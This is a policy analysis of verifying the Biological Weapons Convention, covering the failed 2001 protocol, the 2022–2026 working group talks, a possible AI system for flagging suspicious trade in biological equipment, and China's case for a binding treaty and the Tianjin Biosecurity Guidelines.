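A site's chance of a random visit would also have varied by country. No state could receive more than seven random visits a year, so in a country with 350 declared sites, each could expect one about every fifty years. Small countries would have received more than their share, because every state with a declared site was due at least two visits in five years. If all 160 states had declared a site, this rule alone would have required 64 visits a year, more than the minimum of 60.

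A visit might not expose a cheating state, which would have two weeks to clean up and could keep inspectors out of rooms that held evidence. Suppose inspectors still had a one-in-four chance of noticing a violation on each visit, which is probably generous. With 2,500 sites and 90 visits a year, a state that hid weapons work at one declared site would face about a 9% chance of exposure through random visits over ten years.

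Supporters of the protocol were counting on declarations, visits and investigations to work together. Rosenberg cites an argument by Douglas MacEachin, a former senior CIA official, that even occasional visits would make a cheater reluctant to use a legitimate factory as cover. The cheater could move to an undeclared site, but would then have no innocent explanation for the equipment there, and failing to declare the site could be a violation. If another government's intelligence service found the site, that government could ask for an investigation.

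This argument is persuasive for large facilities that clearly should have been declared. It is much weaker for the many small laboratories and drug plants that the text exempted, where a cheater could keep an innocent cover story and expect no random visits.

### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. Speakers for more than 50 participating states had just endorsed it as the basis for an agreement. In the speech, released as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued that the protocol would not catch or deter cheats, that it would put biodefence and trade secrets at risk, and that some countries were using the talks to attack export controls.

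Mahley objected mainly that the CWC was the wrong model. The ingredients of chemical weapons are often toxic and corrosive, so the plants that make them have recognisable features, and economics limits their number. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of potentially relevant sites, and said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give complete or accurate information.

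European surveys had produced much smaller numbers. Italy expected to declare 40 sites, and the five Nordic countries expected to declare 50 in total. The figures differ because Mahley was counting every place where someone could misuse biology, while the Europeans were counting only sites that met the draft criteria for declaration. Pearson and his co-authors argued that it made sense to concentrate on the most relevant sites, and that the CWC also exempts plants below certain thresholds. That is a fair defence of the declarations, but a cheater could still choose an exempt site.

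Iraq offers some evidence that intrusive inspections can uncover a biological weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors there had far greater powers than the protocol would have granted. They noticed that Iraq had imported much more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. It admitted putting them into weapons only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected the following month. Even so, the inspectors needed four years and the authority to go almost anywhere in a defeated country.

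Rosenberg conceded that no verification system could detect violations with high confidence. She argued that the protocol was meant to make cheating riskier and provide a way to settle false accusations. She also pointed out that American demands had caused many of its weaknesses, including the exemptions for biodefence sites. James Leonard, a former American ambassador, took a similar view two weeks before the rejection, at the congressional hearing where Mahley testified (*The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001). He acknowledged the text's flaws but thought that completing it would make the United States safer.

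The protocol's supporters had the stronger argument, because the alternative was the BWC alone, with no compulsory declarations and no visits. The protocol's best feature was probably its provision for investigating outbreaks and alleged attacks, since these leave evidence that is difficult to hide. Random visits would have been much less useful, and could even have done some harm if governments had taken a visit that found nothing as proof of innocence.

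The disagreement has continued since the protocol failed. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some experts increasingly think true verification may be impossible because biotechnology is dual-use.

### Biodefence and trade secrets

The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and Mahley feared that inspections would reveal sensitive work. Pearson and his co-authors replied that the text did not require states to disclose weaknesses in their defences, and that other countries with biodefence programmes had accepted it.

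Six weeks after the rejection, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built copies of a Soviet germ bomblet and had used commercially available equipment to build a small germ-production plant in Nevada. Officials described both projects as defensive. The plant supported Mahley's claim that a small producer would be hard to find. But the American government would have been alarmed to discover similar projects in another country, which is a good argument for making such programmes more open.

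Drug companies worried about commercial secrets. PhRMA, the American industry's trade association, opposed routine visits but was more willing to accept investigations of specific suspicions. According to Rosenberg, biotechnology companies especially wanted to protect their microbial strains, which is partly why the text ruled out sampling on ordinary visits. Mahley argued that inspectors could still learn a lot from a plant's capacity or the layout of its equipment, and that a company that hid things from them might look guilty.

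Several governments had tested the procedure, and Pearson and his colleagues list eleven trial visits between 1996 and 2000. Nine were at civilian sites such as vaccine and pharmaceutical plants, and two were at biodefence facilities in Spain and Australia. The hosts also included Britain, Germany, Switzerland and Iran, but not the United States. Pearson and his colleagues conclude that the trials showed minimal risk to commercial or national security information. The trials are weaker evidence on whether visits would detect cheating, because the hosts were cooperating and had no weapons programme to hide.

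Experience with chemical inspections was also reassuring. British companies reported in 1999 that their early fears about confidentiality were unfounded. Mahley himself told Congress in September 2000 that CWC inspections had not compromised sensitive American information, and that he was confident of achieving the same protection in biology. Pearson and his co-authors compared the maximum of seven random visits a year with the 22,000 inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration. The burden would therefore have been small, though a company may reasonably trust its own government's inspectors more than a team that includes foreigners.

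The argument about trade secrets was therefore weaker than the argument about detection. Letting the host control access and banning samples protected companies but also made the visits less likely to find anything.

### Export controls and China's role

Developing countries continued to complain during the talks about export controls, including those of the Australia Group. One disputed passage in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's negotiating text would have made members promise never to use the convention to limit transfers for peaceful purposes. Mahley quoted another delegation as saying that parallel export control regimes "have to be dissolved" among members of the protocol.

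The composite text did not go that far. It would have required each state to review its laws on transfers of relevant agents, equipment and technology and to strengthen them if necessary. The Australia Group could have continued, although its critics would have gained a permanent forum for their complaints. That would have been a political nuisance rather than a legal threat. Mahley's objection applied more to what some delegations wanted than to what the chairman had written.

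China's role is harder to establish. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes China as an active participant that regretted the failure of the talks, but does not mention what China proposed or opposed. The negotiating text does not show which countries were behind its brackets, and Mahley did not name the delegations he quoted.

In July 1998, 29 states, including the United States, Britain and Japan, signed a joint paper calling for declarations, visits to facilities and rapid investigations. China did not sign. China's absence is only weak evidence that it opposed such measures, since Russia and South Africa did not sign either, and South Africa was among the most active contributors to the talks.

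China's views on export controls were clearer. It stayed outside the Australia Group and shared the complaint behind the disputed passage, whether or not it had proposed the wording. None of these documents shows how intrusive China wanted visits to be or how many votes it thought an investigation should need. China can fairly say that the United States stopped the protocol, but China's regret is not evidence that it would have accepted a stronger one.

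### The breakdown in December 2001

The composite text would have entered into force after 65 ratifications, including a minimum number from each region, so no single country could have blocked it at that stage. Pearson and his co-authors urged the other states to finish the protocol without the United States. But the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, and many governments doubted the value of a protocol that did not cover the country with the largest biodefence programme and biotechnology industry.

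That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The BWC's review conference opened in Geneva on 19 November. The American delegation proposed voluntary measures by individual states, with no binding treaty commitment, which *International Criminal Law and Sanctions to Reinforce the BWC* describes as "mostly old ideas". On the last day, 7 December, it also proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The late demand angered European allies, and the delegates suspended the conference for a year without adopting a final declaration. The Ad Hoc Group has not met since, although BWC members have never formally ended its mandate.

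## Attempts since 2022 to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, with and without AI

After the protocol failed in 2001, BWC members did not return to verification until 2022, when their Ninth Review Conference created a working group on strengthening the convention and gave it 60 days of meetings over four years. By August 2026 the group had agreed on more than 90% of a draft report, but the draft's only proposal on verification is another round of talks. In September 2025 President Donald Trump suggested an "AI verification system" instead.

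### A broad mandate and a veto for every member

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists seven subjects: international cooperation, scientific developments, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national implementation, help for members attacked with biological weapons, and the convention's institutions and finances. The list is long because governments want different things from the treaty. A promise to do more for peaceful cooperation was key to reaching any agreement at the 2022 conference, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), written from the negotiations by the analyst Richard Guthrie.

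The group works by consensus, so any member can block its report. Agreement on individual paragraphs is provisional, and members can withdraw it if the whole text fails. In 2024 many governments wanted to hold a special conference in 2025 to adopt the two most advanced proposals, on scientific advice and on cooperation. Russia blocked the plan near the end of the December session by offering its own interpretation of the group's mandate.

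Requiring consensus has an advantage, because a verification system that Russia or the United States refused to join would leave out a country that once had one of the largest biological weapons programmes. But it also lets a single government delay measures that would hardly affect that government, such as setting up a panel of scientists.

### How the two proposed mechanisms would work

BWC members now review relevant science briefly at conferences held every five years. Under the proposed scientific mechanism, a Review Group open to experts from every member state would report to governments each year. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 members would do part of the work. Temporary groups could study particular questions, normally at 60 days' notice.

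Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the working group, raised the subject of AI-designed viruses in August 2026. If members wanted advice on it, a temporary group of virologists and computer scientists could assess what the design tools can do and report to governments. The temporary group could not inspect a laboratory or rule that a country had broken the treaty.

The experts would serve as individuals, but governments would nominate them. Delegates have not settled what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest. They have also argued over whether the experts' reports should require consensus. Many of those who want consensus would accept reports that set out conflicting views, which seems the minimum for useful advice.

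The cooperation mechanism would pay for work such as laboratory training and disease detection in countries that request help. A small Steering Group would recommend a programme of projects, and an Advisory Group of all members would approve it as a package. The money would come from voluntary contributions. India pointed out in August that the plan had originally relied on compulsory contributions, and that members had dropped these to seek consensus.

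In 2026, the United States objected to taking money from donors that are not member states, such as the European Union. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute alone if the EU could not. Guthrie would judge the mechanism by whether it attracts new money, since otherwise it would only reroute funds for projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

Both mechanisms would depend on the convention's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, which has four staff. The October 2025 draft would have raised that to seven. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) warns that new mechanisms will matter only if members have the resources, expertise and political support to use them.

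### From half a draft to the last five days

The 2022 conference had urged the working group to finish by the end of 2025 if it could. At the December 2025 session, delegates got only as far as page 21 of a 29-page draft. They had agreed on about half of the text, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). They adopted only a procedural report, which recorded that the session had taken place and which papers it had received.

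The annual meeting of member states followed three days later. It was scheduled for three days but closed on the first because the 119 delegations could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025). Russia has blocked the rules since 2022 over how observers may take part. Delegations submitted their statements in writing instead.

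Work sped up in 2026, and in February delegates agreed that the 2027 review conference should set up a new group on compliance and verification, open to all members. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes their disagreement about its scope. The United States wanted verification to cover Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Other delegations wanted it to cover more of the treaty, and some wanted to include Article X, which covers the right to peaceful exchange.

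Delegates also disagreed over whether every verification measure must be legally binding. One side argued that no voluntary system has ever worked, while the other wanted a binding core with voluntary additions. The second design is sensible as long as the core includes access to sites, because a state with something to hide could decline a voluntary visit.

In August the delegates settled how the science mechanism would report, who would sit on its committee and how members would review their yearly confidence-building reports. They also agreed on nearly all of the new verification group's agenda. By the end, they had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The rest included some of the hardest questions, such as whether the new bodies must also work by consensus and what the annual meetings may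 decide between review conferences.

Even a complete report would be a modest step towards verification. The new group would study declarations, visits and investigations. Under the October 2025 draft, it would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032. Binding measures would then probably need a further agreement and ratification by each country.

### The dispute over transfer controls

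NTI says transfer controls are particularly contested. Some importing countries want the right to challenge a refused export licence, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves whether a sale could contribute to a weapon. Several delegations also regard economic sanctions as incompatible with Article X.

Both sides can quote earlier review conferences. The conferences said that members should not use Article III, the ban on helping others get biological weapons, to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes. They also called for export controls that allow transfers only when the intended use is permitted. Neither statement establishes who decides what a buyer intends.

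India and Norway led small-group talks on the problem in August 2026, and their facilitator described "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone". India proposed language for the cooperation mechanism's Advisory Group, and a UN transcript records a plan to make that group the forum where members build trust over Article X. Delegates agreed on one paragraph after rewriting it to recall what earlier conferences had said, but left part of it unresolved. This approach may allow the report to pass, but it gives the importers no way to overturn a refusal.

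The quarrel also weakens the incentive to accept verification, because a government that expects exporters to deny it equipment gets less in return for opening its laboratories. It may also fear that exporters will use the information it provides for verification to refuse future licences.

### The session of December 2026

The tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. In a video address, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week. He warned that AI and other new tools were making biology's destructive power more accessible, and that "technology is outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The Brussels Times reports that he also said the convention lacks verification, a permanent body to assess science,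 and a dedicated arrangement for cooperation. The proposed mechanisms are meant to fill the last two gaps.

The annual meeting of member states was due to follow from 14 to 16 December and set the dates of the 2027 review conference. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". According to CBW Events, individual delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice. That treaty bans the use of biological weapons and has no equivalent of Article X, so its members could discuss investigations without also bargaining over technology. But it does not ban making the weapons, and a state can run a secret programme for decades without using one.

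### The American proposal

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain in the speech what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen when it found something suspicious. The last question matters most because the system would need a new agreement if it could trigger inspections, but not if it only advised governments.

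The United States has not used the working group to turn the idea into treaty language. CBW Events records that the United States tried to narrow the scope of verification in February and questioned the words "legally-binding" in August. Neither account mentions an American text on an AI system. Washington may prefer to develop the system with allies first, which would be quicker but would make the system harder for rivals to trust.

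The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, welcomed Trump's initiative soon after the speech, but Russia has been less accommodating in Geneva. One of its priorities there is to make members report their military laboratories abroad, which fits its accusations against the United States. China still wants a negotiated, legally binding protocol, and a US-led system would not meet that demand.

Independent specialists were divided. Fluegel's 2025 article presented the speech as an opportunity, because it put an American president behind BWC verification again, but also quoted doubts that anyone can truly verify the treaty. Both reactions are reasonable, since AI can help with only some parts of verification.

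### What AI could do

AI could sort open-source information, such as scientific papers, patents, job advertisements, satellite images and local news about outbreaks. A language model can read the text in dozens of languages and pick out, for example, a veterinary institute that has stopped publishing but is hiring aerosol engineers. A human analyst could find this pattern only by choosing to look at that institute.

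AI could also compare members' confidence-building reports from year to year and with other records. If a high-containment laboratory appears in a construction tender but never in its government's reports, a model could flag the omission. This comparison would work poorly for countries that report little. The October 2025 draft would let members that have trouble with the forms file partial reports for now, so a gap in a report may reflect a staff shortage.

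A model could check a laboratory's camera footage, door logs and equipment records for unusual activity. It could run on the site's own computers and send out only alerts, which would protect trade secrets. However, inspectors would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the sensors, and staff could do the forbidden work in a room without them.

Trade is probably the most promising source of data, because an outside party also keeps records. UN inspectors noticed Iraq's surplus of growth medium by comparing its imports with its needs, and an AI system could routinely make the same comparison for thousands of buyers.

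The system receives customs declarations, shipping documents and company registers, which give the seller, the buyer, the weight and a description of the goods. Growth medium has its own customs heading, but fermenters fall under broad headings for machinery, so the written description is important for identifying them.

**Processing.** A language model matches each description to the items on export control lists and groups differently spelled company names that refer to the same buyer. A statistical model then estimates how much a hospital or vaccine plant of that size would normally buy.

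The output is a ranked list, for analysts, of buyers whose purchases do not fit their stated business, with the documents attached. An entry might show that a small animal-feed company bought ten times as much growth medium as its sales could explain.

The system may have flagged the feed company by mistake, because the company is a wholesaler that resells to others or because a clerk entered kilograms as tonnes. The system would also miss a buyer that split its orders among front companies or bought from a domestic producer, as well as anything its designers had not thought to include. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that measures must also cover threats to agriculture and to military equipment, and a model built around human diseases could easily overlook both.

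### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 10,000 buyers worldwide purchase this kind of equipment and material, and ten of them supply a secret weapons programme. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would also have very few violators. The system can be set to flag buyers readily or only when the evidence is strong:

| Setting | Violators flagged | Innocent buyers flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
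|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: catches 90% of violators, wrongly flags 2% of innocent buyers | 9 of 10 | About 200 | 4% |
| Strict: catches 60% of violators, wrongly flags 0.2% of innocent buyers | 6 of 10 | About 20 | 23% |

At the sensitive setting, the system correctly clears 98% of innocent buyers, yet 96% of its alarms are false because there are 999 innocent buyers for every violator. The failed protocol would have allowed 90 random visits a year, so checking all 209 alarms in person would take more than two years. The strict setting produces far fewer alarms but misses four violators.

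The alarms would still be valuable, because a buyer flagged at the sensitive setting has about a one in 23 chance of being a violator, compared with one in 1,000 for a buyer picked at random. Analysts could check each flagged buyer against a second source, such as job advertisements. If that source had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those in the trade data, about eight violators and four innocent buyers would remain flagged. In practice the mistakes would often coincide, since a new vaccine plant imports unusual amounts of equipment and hires unusual specialists at the same time.

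Nobody could measure the system's real error rates with much confidence, because investigators have documented only a handful of biological weapons programmes, most of them decades old. Developers could test the system by hiding invented violations in real trade data, but this would show only how well it detects the tricks its testers thought of.

### Access, intent and who judges

Even if an AI system correctly flags a suspicious site, inspectors have no right to enter it, because the BWC does not oblige members to admit them. Governments can also withhold the records that the system needs, and those with something to hide have the most reason to do so.

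Intent is even harder to verify. Under the general-purpose criterion, whether a fermenter is legal depends on what it is for, and purchase records rarely show that. AI could search a programme's archive for orders and test results much faster than people can, but someone would first have to obtain the archive, and that may take a defector, as it did to expose the Soviet programme.

Members also disagree about who should judge the evidence. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons at a UN member's request, without a Security Council vote. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) that Russia and 17 other countries had called on Guterres in October 2026 to review that mechanism. Governments that dispute the procedures of human investigators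 will also dispute an AI model built by another government.

Publishing the model and its data would let accused governments check its reasoning, but it would also let a cheater test a cover story before placing an order. Keeping the model secret would prevent this, but everyone else would have to trust its owner. The best compromise seems to be for an international secretariat to run the model and let experts from several rival countries examine it in confidence. The BWC's four-person secretariat could not do this now, and members would still have to agree on how many votes are needed to approve a visit after an alarm.

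## China's case for treaties and the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines

China wants a legally binding verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, and it repeated this demand in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. It also promotes the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, a set of voluntary principles for scientists. Chinese officials have rarely tied either to AI, so any description of China's position on AI and biological weapons is partly inference.

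### What China asks for

The white paper was China's first on arms control in two decades, according to Mokry's *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (2025). In it, China's State Council Information Office calls for a BWC protocol "with an effective verification mechanism" and supports a "dedicated global biological arms control and biosecurity agency". The white paper does not specify the agency's powers or who would fund it. SIPRI's *Chemical, biological and health security threats* reports that Kazakhstan had been promoting an International Agency for Biological Safety since 2020. China may have that proposal in mind, or a biological counterpart to the OPCW.

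In the white paper, China also calls for the UN to lead in writing rules for new technologies and for developing countries to have more say. It argues that rules and codes of conduct from "certain country blocs" cannot replace norms that all countries accept.

These demands date back to at least September 2021, when the Chinese ambassador Li Song said he hoped the next review conference would restart the protocol negotiations, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2021). The conference created the present working group instead. In December 2023 China sent the group a paper, which UNODA lists as *Verification Mechanism of the Biological Weapons Convention under New Circumstances*. According to a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the paper argues that verification is the best way to ensure compliance and build trust, and that the group should prepare for new negotiations.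 The summary does not cover three questions that negotiators spent much of the 1990s on: how many sites inspectors would visit, whether they could enter military laboratories, and how many votes an investigation would need.

### Why China prefers a binding treaty

Fujian Li and Yizhe Li, of China Foreign Affairs University, give the fullest version of the argument in UNODA's anniversary volume on the BWC. They regard verification as an established norm in arms control and see no reason to make an exception for biology. They also insist that verification be non-discriminatory, applying to the United States and its allies on the same terms as to everyone else. Their university trains Chinese diplomats, so their account is probably close to the official one, although they wrote under their own names.

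The United States rejects the comparison with other weapons, as it did in 2001. In a paper to the working group, published by the United Nations, it calls the verification of biological weapons "unique" and asks for a different approach. Even if biology is unique, that only justifies verifying differently, and the paper leaves open the possibility of legally binding measures.

China's experience with the CWC shows that a binding treaty can help a country press for compliance but doesn't guarantee it. The convention requires Japan to destroy the chemical weapons it abandoned in China, which have poisoned more than 2,000 people since 1945, according to the white paper. Japan has missed four deadlines and may miss a fifth in 2027, and the Chinese delegation complains that Japan cut its budget for the work by 22% in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The treaty gives China a legal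 claim, a timetable and a yearly conference at which to embarrass Japan, but it has not made Japan finish destroying the weapons.

### The complaint about export controls

In biology, China's complaint that non-proliferation rules hold back developing countries is mainly about the Australia Group. Each member decides on its own export licences, but agrees to consult any member that has recently refused a sale before approving the same sale itself. One refusal can therefore make it hard for a buyer to get the same equipment from any member, and the buyer's government has no say in the group.

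The white paper does not call for abolishing the Australia Group. China keeps in contact with the group and urges it to remain "technical" and not interfere with normal trade. China also belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which does similar work for nuclear exports, and has its own control list for biological items. China therefore objects mostly to who writes the rules. In 2016, China and Pakistan proposed an export control and cooperation regime within the BWC, where every member would have a say.

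China has also taken the complaint to the UN General Assembly, which in 2021 adopted a Chinese resolution that called for removing "undue restrictions" on peaceful technology. The United States and most of its allies voted against it. Mokry reads the white paper's emphasis on fairness as a deliberate appeal to countries that feel marginalised by export controls.

The white paper does not count refused licences or name a vaccine plant that went without equipment, so it is hard to judge how much harm the controls do. India, a long-standing critic of such controls, joined the Australia Group in 2018, which suggests that a developing country can find membership more useful than opposition. Still, a small country with no prospect of joining can reasonably complain about a system that gives it no way to appeal.

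The BWC working group argued over this again on 21 August 2026. The dispute concerned a sentence asking members to keep their transfer rules consistent with the convention, "including inter alia" Article X, which promises peaceful exchange. A UN transcript records that China, Iran, Cuba and Belarus wanted to name the article, while the United States, France, Germany and Japan preferred to refer to the convention as a whole. The United States then offered to accept the reference if members were also encouraged to use Article X assistance to support the whole convention, including Article III, which bans transfers for weapons. China refused, saying the two articles had no direct relation.

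That refusal is hard to reconcile with China's call for balance. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, delivered ten months earlier, Shen (2025) asked countries to implement Article X and Resolution 1540 "in an integrated manner", and Resolution 1540 requires export controls. China may have feared that rich countries would pay for customs training and count it as the technology exchange that Article X promises. This is a fair concern, but China could have addressed it by asking for a limit on such spending.

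### Where AI comes in

Shen mentioned AI and weapons together only when discussing chemical weapons. He said China supported tackling the challenges of AI in that field, and offered to help developing countries build their expertise. His remarks on biology covered verification, UN investigations and the Tianjin Guidelines, but not AI.

The white paper names AI as a concern in its chemical section, but its biosecurity section refers only to "new biotechnologies". Its separate discussion of AI is about military uses. Another chapter warns that scientific progress has complicated the risk of non-state actors acquiring weapons of mass destruction. That progress presumably includes AI, but the white paper does not say so. China's domestic AI safety framework does warn that models could spread knowledge of such weapons, but it presents this as guidance for managing AI, not as an argument for a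 protocol.

Chinese specialists outside government have been more direct. NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) lists AI among the technologies that create new risks and calls for cooperation to stop non-state actors from misusing biology. CACDA, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, has close ties to the government, but the statement came from an unofficial dialogue in Beijing and commits neither China nor the United States. Li and Li discuss AI mainly as a way to help inspectors, for example by detecting irregular research.

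China would presumably apply the treaty route to AI, since the BWC covers biological weapons however people make them. But the protocol China wants would mainly check on governments and would do little about a private person with a chatbot. Li and Li recommend what they call "soft governance" for that threat, and their main example is the Tianjin Guidelines.

### How the guidelines came about

The guidelines began as a code of conduct that China and Pakistan proposed to the BWC in 2016. China hosted a seminar on a draft in Tianjin in 2018. In January 2021, Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 140 science academies, began work on the final version, a shorter set of principles. Bugos (2021) reports in *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines* that the US State Department and the Chinese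 Foreign Ministry both supported the project.

The organisers held two workshops with scientists from four continents, and the InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the result in July 2021. China and Pakistan's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021) then presented the text to BWC members. It has ten principles:

| Principle | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Ethical standards | Use biology for peaceful purposes and guard against misuse |
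| Laws and norms | Know and obey the relevant law, including the ban on biological weapons |
| Responsible conduct | Be aware that research could serve weapons, and prevent misuse of products, data, expertise and equipment |
| Research participants | Protect the welfare of people and animals in studies |
| Research process | Consider security at every stage, with oversight by the institution |
| Education and training | Teach staff the law and train them regularly in ethics |
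| Publication | Balance the benefits of publishing against the possible harm |
| Public engagement | Explain benefits and risks, and argue for peaceful uses |
| Institutions | Monitor risks and keep facilities from harmful use |
| International cooperation | Share good practice and help respond to biological threats |

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines define "scientists" broadly to include people who fund, manage or oversee biological work in companies as well as universities. They do not specify which research is too dangerous, and they have no penalties.

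### How a principle becomes a rule

The guidelines have practical force only when an institution turns them into rules it can enforce. To apply the principle that scientists should consider security at every stage, a university could add a question about misuse to its project application form. It would then decide which answers require a review, appoint a committee, and forbid work to start without the committee's approval. It would also need a way to check whether researchers had answered honestly, and a penalty, such as loss of funding, if they had not.

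The guidelines leave most of the difficult decisions to the institutions that adopt them. Two universities could truthfully report that they had incorporated the same principle, even if one reviewed every project on dangerous pathogens and the other showed new staff a video.

Voluntary restraint can lead to binding rules, as it did in recombinant DNA research. In 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments, and researchers largely complied. This gave the US National Institutes of Health time to develop detailed guidelines, which it issued in 1976. Its grant holders had to follow them, and compliance became routine.

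### A scientist who trains a biological AI model

A university biologist who trains a model on viral genomes to help design vaccines is a scientist under the guidelines' definition. A software engineer on the same project probably is too, because the work includes biology, but an engineer who trains a general chatbot probably is not.

Before training, the biologist should ask what the model might learn from each kind of data. The biologist could leave out viruses that infect humans. The developers of Evo 2, a large genome model released in 2025, excluded these for safety reasons, along with viruses that infect animals and plants. For a vaccine project, excluding human viruses could remove the data that make the model useful, and the guidelines do not say how to weigh that loss.

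The university should oversee the project while it is under way. Its biosafety committee may be used to approving experiments with physical samples and may have no one who can assess an AI model. The guidelines' principle on institutions would justify hiring such a person or consulting outside experts, but it does not require any particular test of the model's abilities.

The hardest decision is whether to publish the trained model. Under the publication principle, the biologist should balance benefits against harm. One biologist could release the weights so that laboratories in poor countries can design vaccines, while another could restrict access to approved users because nobody can recall a model once it is public. Both could cite the guidelines, which also call for scientists to cooperate internationally. The guidelines list good questions for this case, but they leave the decision to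 the biologist, who has the most to gain from publishing.

### Whether codes change conduct

Direct evidence on whether the Tianjin Guidelines change behaviour is lacking. China and Pakistan asked BWC members to share their experience of spreading the guidelines and to report back by the next review conference. Those reports would have given some information about who had adopted which guidelines, but not about whether they behaved differently as a result.

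Research on codes of ethics in other fields suggests that a written code alone does little to change behaviour. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from their field. Telling some of them to consider their profession's code of ethics made no observable difference to their decisions. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), who combined many studies of behaviour at work, found that having a code had no detectable effect on unethical choices, but enforcing one reduced them. Neither study concerned biologists, and dilemmas on paper may not predict what people do in a laboratory. Still, the findings fit the history of recombinant DNA, where funding rules backed up the norm.

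The case of He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who created the first gene-edited babies in 2018, shows the limit of codes of conduct. Chinese ethical guidelines already forbade implanting such embryos, but he went ahead using forged ethics approval. A court later sent him to prison. A code could help a careless researcher and give colleagues grounds to object, but someone who intends harm will ignore it.

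### Why the BWC has not adopted the guidelines

The guidelines have a good deal of support. In 2021 the US State Department called the InterAcademy Partnership's endorsement "an excellent first step", although it did not comment on China's presentation of the text to BWC members. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the World Health Organization included the guidelines in its global guidance on responsible life science. Brazil joined China and Pakistan in a statement on them in August 2025 (UNODA, 2025). In November 2025 participants from China and ten Southeast Asian countries endorsed them as "a practical model", according to the *Co-chairs Summary of the Second Regional Workshop* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

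BWC members decide by consensus. China and Pakistan wanted the 2022 review conference to endorse the guidelines, but the conference agreed on little beyond creating the working group. The word "endorse" in the group's draft report was later weakened to "acknowledge". In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the sentence, and Iran suggested "take note". China replied that it would not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge", according to CBW Events.

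CBW Events does not record an American reason. The text had hardly changed since the State Department supported its drafting, so the most likely explanation is reluctance to give China a diplomatic success. The choice of verb makes very little practical difference, because any university can already use the guidelines and even a full endorsement would leave them voluntary. The proposal to have members report on the use of the guidelines would have been more valuable than the endorsement.

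### Is a protocol cheap to demand?

Sceptics suspect that China can safely ask for a protocol because it will never have to comply with one. The United States left the negotiations in 2001, and there is still no consensus. Mokry argues more generally that Beijing uses selective transparency to look responsible while avoiding constraints that would bind it and other states equally. Her clearest evidence concerns nuclear weapons, where China resists any cap on its arsenal, so it applies less directly to biology.

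China can point to burdens it has accepted besides its many chemical inspections. It has reported to BWC members every year since 1989 and nominates experts and laboratories for UN investigations of alleged attacks. It also helped pay for research on how verification could work, including *Verifying the BWC* (Revill, 2023), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute. China has not been the main obstacle in the working group either; CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations raising objections in recent sessions.

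But China has also tried to limit what inspectors may conclude. It opposed the 2018 decision to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and Shen still objects to attribution beyond the convention's mandate. Under a biological protocol with the same limits, inspectors could confirm an attack but might not be allowed to name the attacker. China would make its demand much more convincing by publishing a draft with rules for visits to military laboratories and for votes that an accused great power could not easily block.

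### Accusations on both sides

The United States doubts that China complies with the treaty it wants to strengthen. In April 2021 the State Department reported "compliance concerns" about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions, because the work could have both medical and hostile uses. Later reports added that the United States could not tell whether China had eliminated a weapons programme it believes China once ran. These are suspicions, and outsiders cannot assess much of the supporting evidence because it is classified. China says it has always fulfilled its obligations and cites its unverified yearly reports.

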